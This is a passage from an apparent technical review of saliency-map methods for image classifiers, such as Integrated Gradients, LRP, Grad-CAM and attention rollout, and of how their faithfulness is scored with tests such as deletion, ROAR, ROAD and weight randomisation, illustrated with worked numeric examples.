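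In the three-cell image where either A or B is enough, Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives A and B 0.3 each. It also gives them 0.3 each when both are needed, with S = 0.2 + 0.6ab. These results equal the Shapley values, but gradient × input gives A and B 0 each in the first case and 0.6 each in the second.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley rule can give different attributions. For F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the whole output because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole path. The Shapley rule credits each input with half. Both attributions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them seems somewhat subjective.

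They nevertheless argued from axioms that Integrated Gradients was unique, but other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out the method within a class of attribution methods. The mathematical argument is sounder than it was in 2017, but someone who doubts the axioms still has no reason to accept its conclusion. Integrated Gradients also depends on the choice of baseline. A black baseline brings back the black-coat problem, since xᵢ − x̄ᵢ is 0 for a black pixel.

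### Noise, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation

Gradient maps of photographs are speckled. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the speckles might accurately reflect what the network uses, but they suspect that the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. When they gradually changed one image into another that looked identical to a person, the gradients for a single pixel changed sharply, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly.

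SmoothGrad averages the fluctuations out. It adds random noise to the image n times and takes the mean of the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + gᵢ), where each gᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Smilkov and colleagues settled on a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change after about 50 samples. They judged by eye whether the highlights lay on the object, so their evidence is about plausibility. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that the sampling is flawed because some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range. It calls the resulting disturbance inherent noise and puts its share as high as 12.6%.

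Averaging over neighbours doesn't fix saturation either. In the one-input example at x = 2, a noise sample with σ = 0.2 would have to fall five standard deviations from the mean to reach the sloping part of the curve. SmoothGrad can also average maps from other methods, and Smilkov and colleagues combined it with Integrated Gradients.

Guided backpropagation, an older method from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), gets clean pictures from one backward pass by changing the rule at each ReLU. An ordinary gradient passes a ReLU only if the unit was active when the network processed the image. DeconvNet, an earlier visualisation method by Zeiler and Fergus, ignores whether the unit was active and blocks negative signals on the way back. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions, so a signal passes only if it is positive and the unit was active. The following example applies the three rules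 to three units with made-up values.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU (forward) | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal arriving from the layer above (backward) | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Passed on by the plain gradient | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Passed on by DeconvNet | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces crisp pictures, with whiskers and eyes in fine detail. But it deletes unit 3, which was active and counted against the class. Wang and colleagues consider it a clear drawback that the method cannot identify evidence that lowers the score. Because the rule discards such evidence at every layer, the result is no longer the gradient of the class score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows nearly identical guided backpropagation maps for the two classes in a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided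 backpropagation also fails the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, which the plain gradient passes.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score, calls it the relevance of the output unit and hands it down layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation law: the relevance in every layer must add up to the same total, f(x). Their basic rule shares out a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

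Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ ) × Rⱼ.

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and h runs over all the inputs of j. A version called the ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it from getting close to zero. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. In practice people mix the rules. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule for the final layer of a tissue classifier and the αβ-rule for its convolutional layers.

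Bach and colleagues note that many different rules can satisfy the conservation law. They give an example that assigns every input the same sign as the prediction, so nothing in an image could count against the class. The map therefore depends heavily on the choice of rule.

LRP also depends on how a network arrives at its score, even if the score is the same. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

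- Network 1: ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )
- Network 2: ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The two networks have the same output for every input, which is 1 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. In network 1, the final unit receives 3 and −1 from its inputs, plus the constant −1. The basic rule ignores the constant and divides the relevance of 1 in the proportions 3/2 and −1/2, so x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets −0.5. Network 2 subtracts the constant earlier, so its final unit receives 2 and −1, and x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

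LRP's result depends on how it treats the constants. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that if the denominators include them, and every non-linear function is piecewise linear like the ReLU, LRP gives exactly the same map as gradient × input. Both networks then get the values 3 and −1, so the map no longer distinguishes them. It also loses completeness at the pixels, because these values add up to 2 and the missing −1 stays with the constants. For an ordinary ReLU network, LRP can therefore amount to one gradient and a multiplication, and it then fails to account for saturation just as gradient × input does.

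### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

All the methods so far carry their calculation back to individual pixels. Class activation mapping (CAM) stops at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps tend to respond to recognisable things such as parts of objects and still record roughly where they are. CAM needs a network that reduces each of these maps to its average and computes the class score as a weighted sum of the averages:

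S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ( Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ ).

Aᵏ is feature map k, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. Swapping the order of the sums gives the right-hand side, where the bracketed term is the CAM value of cell (i, j). The score is the average of these values, plus any constant the network adds.

Many networks have a different ending, and rebuilding and retraining a VGG16 to suit CAM raised its classification error by about 3 percentage points. Grad-CAM avoids the retraining. It proceeds in four steps:

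1. Compute the gradient of the class score, before softmax, with respect to every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer.
2. Average the gradients of each map into one channel weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and replace negative totals with zero: L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ ).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation.

The procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. On a CAM network, the weights equal CAM's up to a constant factor.

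Suppose the last layer has two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid, with these made-up values.

| Cell | Map 1 | Gradient for map 1 | Map 2 | Gradient for map 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |

The gradients average to α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = −0.1. The top-left cell gets 0.3 × 4 − 0.1 × 0 = 1.2, and the same calculation gives the other cells. In the last column, the ReLU has removed the evidence against the class from the bottom-right corner. Selvaraju and colleagues added that step because without it their maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class.

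The hottest cell is also the one where the gradient for map 1 is 0, so a slight change in that activation would not affect the score. Grad-CAM highlights it because the averaging in step 2 spreads the gradients from the other three cells over the whole map. LayerCAM, a later variant, weights each cell by its own gradient if positive, and would highlight only the top-right cell, with a value of 0.6. That isn't necessarily better, since the zero gradient in the top left may be a case of saturation. On a CAM network the averaging has no effect, because the gradient is the same in every cell of a map.

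The grid limits how much detail the map can show. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and enlarging the map smoothly adds no information. Selvaraju and colleagues give the example of a tiger cat. Their map easily locates the cat but can't show why the network predicted that breed, because the stripes are finer than the grid. They restore the stripes by multiplying the map by a guided backpropagation map, which they call Guided Grad-CAM. The fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, and Guided Grad-CAM fails the same randomisation tests.

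A cell's position on the grid can also be misleading. After 13 convolutional layers and four pooling steps, a unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 responds to a 196-by-196-pixel area, which is most of a 224-pixel image. The map shows the unit's value on a 16-pixel square in the middle of that area. If the evidence is near the area's edge, the map puts it in the wrong place.

### Attention and relevance in vision transformers

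A vision transformer seems to come with maps of its own, because the weights with which an attention layer mixes the patches' vectors into the summary vector can be laid out as a heat map. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, warns that such a map is not automatically an explanation. The equations show why. The output of one attention operation for the summary vector is

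Σⱼ sⱼ × (vⱼW + b),

where vⱼ is the vector of patch j, W and b are learned, and the weights sⱼ add up to 1. The heat map shows sⱼ and leaves out the rest. Suppose a simple model attends to patch 1 with weight 0.7 and to patch 2 with weight 0.3, and that their transformed vectors are worth 0.1 and 2 to the "cow" score. Patch 1 adds 0.07 and patch 2 adds 0.6, but the attention map shows patch 1 as more than twice as important. The weights are also the same for every class, so raw attention gives "sheep" and "cow" one and the same map.

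Having many layers makes attention weights even harder to interpret. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) stress in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* that patches exchange information in every layer. By the last layer, the vector at the black sheep's position may carry information from the whole photograph, so a high weight on it is weak evidence that those pixels mattered. ViT-B/16, a common model, also has 12 layers with 12 parallel attention operations (heads) each, so one image produces 144 sets of weights.

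Attention rollout combines them. As *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) sets out the calculation, it averages the heads of each layer into a matrix Aˡ, adds the identity matrix I to represent the skip connection that carries each vector forward unchanged, and multiplies the results for all L layers:

R = (Aᴸ + I) × … × (A¹ + I).

The summary vector's row of R gives the patch scores. Rollout accounts for the mixing between patches, but it still leaves out the class, the transformed vectors and the small networks between attention layers.

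Methods that propagate relevance start from one class score, so their maps can differ between classes. In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined relevance with the gradients of the attention weights, and their method outperformed attention-only methods in their tests. According to *There is More to Attention* (2025), later work refined the rules for operations where relevance propagation becomes numerically unstable, notably softmax and LayerNorm (which rescales each vector to a standard size).

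AttnLRP, one of the current methods, has to get relevance through an attention layer in which two learned quantities multiply each other. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of maps for transformers and convolutional networks, goes through the steps. The output is the product of the attention weights A and the value vectors V (the transformed vectors above), and AttnLRP splits its relevance between the two factors. In the example, half of patch 2's contribution of 0.6 would go to its value vector and half to the weight of 0.3. The half that reaches the weights then has to pass back through the softmax that produced them:

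R(Zᵢⱼ) = Zᵢⱼ × ( R(Aᵢⱼ) − Aᵢⱼ Σₖ R(Aᵢₖ) ),

where Zᵢⱼ is the number that softmax turned into the weight Aᵢⱼ. Z is itself a product of a "query" vector from one patch and a "key" vector from the other, so the relevance splits once more. A patch can thus earn credit for the content it supplied and for its part in setting the weights.

*HiLRP* (2026) handles the softmax differently from AttnLRP. It sorts a transformer's operations into four kinds by their algebraic form. Linear steps follow the usual LRP rules, products split their relevance equally among their inputs, and operations that only pass values along need no rule. For softmax and LayerNorm, it treats the denominator as a fixed number, which makes the step linear and conserves relevance exactly. But patches compete for weight through the softmax denominator, so holding it fixed leaves that competition out of the explanation. AttnLRP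 and HiLRP are both principled, but they can give different maps of the same decision.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) introduces PA-LRP, which assigns relevance to both the content of each image patch and the vector a transformer adds for the patch's position. Earlier methods assigned relevance only to the content. On DeiT, a vision transformer, a map built from the position part alone scored about as well as AttnLRP when the experimenters removed patches and measured the effect on the output. Yet the two maps looked quite different, with AttnLRP highlighting a few scattered patches and the position map covering the whole snake or bird. A good score on such a test therefore does not settle which of two maps is right.

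Jeanneret and colleagues change the network instead. In their Hindered Transformer, patches never exchange information, and the summary vector is a plain sum of contributions from individual patches. The map is therefore part of the calculation, and its values add up to the class score, but the network loses some accuracy. The contributions still depend on each other because the attention weights come from a softmax over all patches, so removing one patch changes what the others contribute.

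### What the methods read and what remains in the map

| Method | What it reads | Same map for two networks with identical scores? |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | Scores of masked images | Yes, with the same masks |
| Gradient, gradient × input | Gradient at the image | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at 20–300 images between baseline and photograph | Yes |
| SmoothGrad (of plain gradients) | Gradients at about 50 noisy copies | Yes, with the same noise |
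| Guided backpropagation | Forward and backward signals at every ReLU | Not in general |
| LRP | Weights and activations in every layer | Not in general |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients of one layer | Not in general |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights in every layer | Not in general |

A gradient map depends only on how the score responds to the pixels, even though software computes the gradient by working back through every layer. It therefore shows no more about the computation in those layers than a RISE map does.

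The methods in the lower half of the table do respond to internal differences, but a reader cannot tell from the map what those differences are. LRP gave 1.5 and −0.5 for one of the small networks above and 2 and −1 for the other, but a reader can't tell from these values that one network subtracts its constant before a ReLU and the other after it. Grad-CAM maps can change even when every score and gradient stays the same. If a network added 5 to every cell of map 1 in the example and the next layer cancelled the effect, the Grad-CAM values would rise by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and all four cells would count as evidence for the class.

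Summing the feature maps discards most of the information these methods use. Grad-CAM computes a weight for each of the 512 feature maps in VGG16's last convolutional layer. These weights and maps might help to show whether the network responded to a dark coat or to four legs, but the heat map keeps only their weighted sum in each cell.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The rims of the lesions received positive values and the interiors negative ones, and they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. The map supports the claim that rim pixels raise the score relative to a black image. It does not show whether the network detects an outline, measures contrast or estimates the size of the lesion, since each of these could put positive values on the rim. They acknowledge leaving open how the input features interact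 and what logic the network uses.

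## How saliency maps are scored

Saliency methods often disagree about the same image, so their developers need a way to compare the maps. The most common tests change the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how the class score changes. Petsiuk and colleagues turned this idea into two metrics, deletion and insertion, which papers from 2026 still report.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion score takes five steps:

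1. Run the classifier on the full image and record the probability of the class.
2. Rank all the pixels by their value in the map, highest first.
3. Set the next N pixels to zero, run the classifier again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat step 3 until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the right pixels first, the probability collapses early and the area under its curve is small. Insertion instead starts from a blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels in the same order and measures the same area, which should now be large.

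The three-cell image from earlier is a small test case. The score is 0.8 if A and B are both visible and 0.2 otherwise. Blank cells replace the blurred starting image.

| Ranking | Scores as cells disappear | Deletion | Scores as cells return | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A, C, B | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3 |
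| C, A, B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3 |

Deletion gives the first two rankings the same score, even though the second puts the irrelevant cell C ahead of B, because the classifier's score cannot fall any further once A is removed. Insertion gives them different scores. If either A or B alone is enough for a high classifier score, insertion gives both rankings 0.7, while deletion gives them 0.5 and 0.7. This is a good reason to report both metrics together.

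Both scores use only the order of the pixels. A RISE map and its corrected version get the same scores, even though only the corrected map gives C a value of zero. Neither score measures whether the values in a map are the right size or have a meaningful sum.

Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant colour but insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image. Pixels inserted into a plain background form a shape with sharp edges, and if that shape is oval, the classifier may report a balloon. Starting from a blurred image reduces this problem, and every method scored higher with it. Blurring a small region does little for deletion, because a good classifier can usually make up for the missing detail from the surroundings and from what the blur leaves behind. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible. This is not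 quite the purpose of an explanation, since a blank patch can fool a classifier just by looking strange.

Their main results are for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion (lower is better) | ResNet50 insertion (higher is better) | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
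| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE comes first in every column. Its ResNet50 results varied by only about 0.0005 over three runs, so the randomness of its masks does not explain its lead there. On VGG16, it leads LIME in deletion by 0.003, about as much as the results vary between runs. RISE also has an advantage in deletion because it makes its maps by setting regions to zero, and the test then sets pixels to zero. This advantage cannot fully explain why RISE comes first, since it leads by more in insertion, which uses a different filler.

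The paper's claim that the values are better for ResNet50, as one would expect from a better classifier, is true only of insertion. All four methods have lower, and so better, deletion scores on VGG16. Comparisons between classifiers mean little, because a classifier that gives lower probabilities to begin with will tend to have a smaller area under both curves, whatever the quality of the map.

### The pointing game

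The pointing game compares a map with boxes that people have drawn around objects. The map counts as a hit if its highest point lies inside a box for the class being explained, and as a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the fraction of maps that are hits, calculated for each class and then averaged over the classes.

On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, RISE scored 87.3% with VGG16, against 80.0% for the best rival. With ResNet50, it scored 88.9%, against 90.6% for CAM. On MSCOCO, a harder collection, RISE again led with VGG16 (50.7% against 49.6%) and trailed CAM with ResNet50 (55.6% against 58.4%). These are good results for a method without access to the network's internals. However, the pointing game tests only one point in each map. Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle, so a map that always pointed to the centre would probably score many hits.

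Petsiuk and colleagues warn against treating pointing accuracy as faithfulness because, as in their example of the car on a road, a box shows where the object is, not what the classifier uses. For the same reason, they designed their two other scores to work without human input. High pointing accuracy is good evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the object itself, and people often use the map to find out whether it does.

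### Retraining after removal

The main objection to deletion, as to RISE's masks, is that half-erased photographs are unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet50 trained on intact photographs classified 0.5% of the damaged ones correctly, compared with 76.68% of intact ones. The same architecture trained from scratch on damaged photographs reached 63.53%. So about 63 of the 76 percentage points lost were due to the images being unfamiliar, not to missing information.

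Hooker and colleagues' remedy is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the maps are good, accuracy should fall steeply. They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, trained five networks each time and tested 18 variants of three methods on three collections of photographs.

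After retraining, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking or a simple edge detector that does not use the classifier, although all three had appeared to work without retraining. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of an image, did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each of these maps before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random.

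Retraining, however, changes what the test is about. The maps explain one network and the accuracy comes from another, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR is therefore more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues' own artificial example illustrates the difference, although they present it as support for retraining. Each example has 16 inputs:

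x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with the label given by whether z is positive.

Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four of the 16 inputs carry the signal z. All 16 also contain the noise η, with strengths given by d. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, as the worst possible ranking would. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative inputs. They count the result with retraining as the correct one.

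A linear model can use those 12 inputs, though, to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. If the fitted model did this, it depended on the "uninformative" inputs, and the early fall in accuracy correctly reflected that dependence. ROAR instead tests which inputs a new model could do without.

Redundancy widens the gap. If two parts of an image carry the same information, a retrained network can use whichever part remains, so removing the part that the original network used doesn't lower accuracy. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing different fractions of the pixels, so that a sudden drop in accuracy shows when the last copy of the information has been removed.

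ROAR also rewards the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels that both ignore the classifier. One erases scattered random pixels and the other erases a single random rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies after retraining on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
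|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores much better on ROAR, even though it explains nothing. This casts doubt on the low scores for gradient maps, whose speckled pattern leaves enough scattered pixels for a new network to learn from. It may also partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad score well, since Hooker and colleagues observed that these methods removed whole objects.

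Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps without using the image or the network. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads high values to neighbouring pixels did so in 74. The results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect, in which smoothing its own method's maps made the method perform as well as Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations.

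Song and colleagues describe a two-pixel example in which ROAR gives the better score to a map that ignores the model. Each pixel is randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the first pixel. Half the models use the first pixel and half use the second. One map correctly reports which pixel each model uses, while another always ranks the first pixel highest. The map that always picks the first pixel scores better because removing that pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label.

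The blurring experiment is weaker evidence than the random rectangle because blurring, unlike the rectangle, can improve a noisy map. It cannot add information about the network, but it can average out the noise, so some of the 76 improvements may have been genuine.

### Filling the holes

A retrained network can also learn from where pixels were erased. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, the test erases it, and the new network infers the answer from the position of the gap. Accuracy stays high, so the map gets a low score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that missing pixels could serve as a cue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed how strong this cue is in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a network on the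 masks alone, without pixel values, to sort CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, into its ten classes. With masks from one saliency method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their alternative, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), makes the holes hard to find. It fills in each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on each other, so the software solves for them all together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averages.

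Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods, all variants of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation. They removed either the most important pixels first, which should make accuracy fall quickly, or the least important first, which should make it fall slowly. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Holes filled with one colour | Holes filled from neighbours |
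|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a single colour, the ranking of saliency methods changed completely depending on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. Better filling made the two rankings much more similar. It also made retraining almost irrelevant, so ROAD leaves it out. Scoring one method then took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes, and the score applies to the original network again, which answers the complaint about ROAR.

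ROAD still favours blurry maps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the two blurring filters improved ROAD results in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than they improved ROAR results. This may be because ROAD fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. That works very well for a single missing pixel, so removing scattered pixels hardly changes the image, but removing a solid block leaves a smooth patch with no detail. A map that correctly picks out thin whiskers would therefore score poorly, and one that covers the whole face would score well. Similarly, Petsiuk and colleagues rejected blurring for deletion because a classifier can recover a small blurred region.

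### Whether the scores agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied methods from psychological testing to the scores themselves. Their idea is that a score can be consistent without being right, but it cannot be right without being consistent. They tested the area over the perturbation curve, a relative of deletion:

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ [ f(x₀) − f(xₖ) ], for k from 1 to L.

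Here x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k pixels have changed, and f is the probability of the predicted class. AOPC is roughly the average drop in probability. They calculated it both by changing the most important pixels first, where a large drop is good, and by changing the least important first, where a small drop is good. They changed at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. For the other score they tested, they changed one pixel at a time and correlated the drop in probability with the pixel's value in the map.

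The results depended on details that papers rarely justify. When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient × input scored best with the average colour as filler, and SHAP scored best with random colours. When the least important pixels were replaced first, the ranking reversed, with an edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, in the lead and gradient × input last.

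Tomsett and colleagues attribute part of this reversal to the use of the average colour to replace pixels. An edge detector gives low values to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the classifier could use. Painting over every pixel along an edge changes the edge's contrast without removing it. The reversal is therefore partly due to how images look, regardless of how good the maps are.

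Rankings also changed from one image to the next. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones, never exceeded 0.48, and fell to 0.37 or less without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The method with the best average score can easily produce the worst map for a particular photograph, so someone looking at the cow map can't judge it by the method's average.

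For SHAP, the correlation between the two versions of AOPC was 0.77 across images. Because large values are good in one version and bad in the other, the images on which SHAP did well by one standard were mostly those on which it did badly by the other. The likely reason is that some images are fragile, so the classifier's score falls sharply whichever pixels change. Frog images fit this explanation, since their maps did better than those of other classes when the most important pixels were changed first and worse when the least important were changed first.

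These results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues claim to have shown only that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues more broadly that no single score should be treated as authoritative and that papers should report where scores disagree. This advice is sensible, but scores that share a fault will agree because of it. ROAR and ROAD both favor blurry maps, so a method that scores best on both has not passed two independent tests.

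### Images with a known answer

Testing a map directly requires knowing what the classifier used. Researchers therefore build artificial images in which they control what determines the label. *FunnyBirds* (2023) contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of cartoon-like birds from 50 invented species. Every bird has five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The software that draws the birds can leave out any part, and it records which pixels belong to each.

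Drawing the same bird without a beak avoids many of the problems caused by covering the beak with a grey patch, although the bird still looks odd. The resulting drop in the class score measures the beak's importance. A good map should rank the parts by the size of these drops. Removing a part never turns a bird into a different valid species, because every complete bird has all five parts.

The ground truth in such a test only covers parts, so the test cannot show whether a map is right about individual pixels or about colour as opposed to shape. Redundancy also remains a problem, because if the beak and the tail are each enough to identify the species, removing one may not change the classifier's output even if the classifier uses both.

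Knowing how the images were generated also does not reveal what a classifier learned from them. Hooker and colleagues knew which four of their 16 inputs carried the signal, but the other 12 could also be useful to the fitted model. *FunnyBirds* avoids this problem if the experimenter measures how each part affects the actual classifier. Results on generated images may also not carry over to photographs. Tomsett and colleagues tried generating images from simple rules so that they would know the correct maps, but they had to use very simple models, and the results gave little indication of what happened with more complex ones.

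### RISE as a control in factory inspection

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, a preprint, shows how much the choice of test can matter. It examines four networks that sort maps of semiconductor wafers by their pattern of defects, and it explains each network with the method that suits its structure. It uses attention rollout for the vision transformer ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the other three, which include Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid like a convolutional network. It also applies RISE to all four as a control. The last two columns come from a second experiment, on MVTec AD, a collection of product photographs that the networks sort into good and defective. All figures are deletion scores, so lower is better.

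| Network | Wafers, own method | Wafers, own method, blur filler | Wafers, RISE | Products, own method | Products, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |

On the wafers, attention rollout looks twice as faithful as Grad-CAM, but the four networks score nearly the same with RISE. The audit concludes that the differences came from the explanation methods, not the networks. Without the RISE control, someone might have decided that vision transformers are easier to explain.

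The size of RISE's lead is less reliable, because the test sets pixels to zero, as RISE does when it makes its maps. This is a reasonable way to remove a defect from a wafer map, where zero means background, but it still favours RISE. When the audit blurred the pixels instead, attention rollout lost its advantage and ResNet18 came first. The audit did not repeat the test on the RISE maps with blur, so it is not known whether they would still lead.

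On the product photographs, RISE scored worse than the network's own method in three of four cases. Finer mask grids did not fix this, but the audit does not report using more masks with them. The experiment covers only one training run per network and 200 images, all of defective products.

For DenseNet121 with RISE, deletion was 0.938 and insertion, which in this audit starts from a blank image, was 0.937. The average probability of "defective" stayed near 0.94 whether pixels were being removed or restored. The problem may be that a blank patch on a product looks like a defect, so hiding the real defect does not lower the probability. Hiding pixels would then change the probability too little for either RISE or the deletion test to show which pixels matter.

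The audit also compared the maps with outlines people had drawn around the defects. Attention rollout on ViT-Tiny overlapped with the outlines most, at 0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1, but had the worst deletion score of the four networks' own methods. The audit interprets this as a gap between finding the defect and explaining the model. That may be right, but if the network mistakes blank patches for defects, the deletion score cannot show which map was closer to what the network used.

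## Randomisation tests: does the map depend on what the model learned?

Unlike deletion, insertion and related tests, which change the image, randomisation tests keep the image the same and replace some of the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, then check whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues introduced these tests for saliency maps. They argued that everything a network has learned is in its weights, so if a method draws nearly the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights, the map cannot help anyone find a fault in the trained network.

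"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses the edge detector as a warning example. This image-processing tool marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no classifier, yet its output for a photograph looks strikingly like some saliency maps of the same photograph. A person who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may easily mistake it for an explanation of why a classifier chose the label "bird".

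### Randomising weights and labels

In cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, one block at a time. They started with the block nearest the class scores and worked down to the pixels in 17 stages, making a new map at each stage. They also randomised a single layer and left the rest as trained, to separate the influence of upper and lower layers. They ran tests on small networks too, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits in white on black) and Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes). The results were the same whether they drew the new weights from a truncated normal or a uniform distribution.

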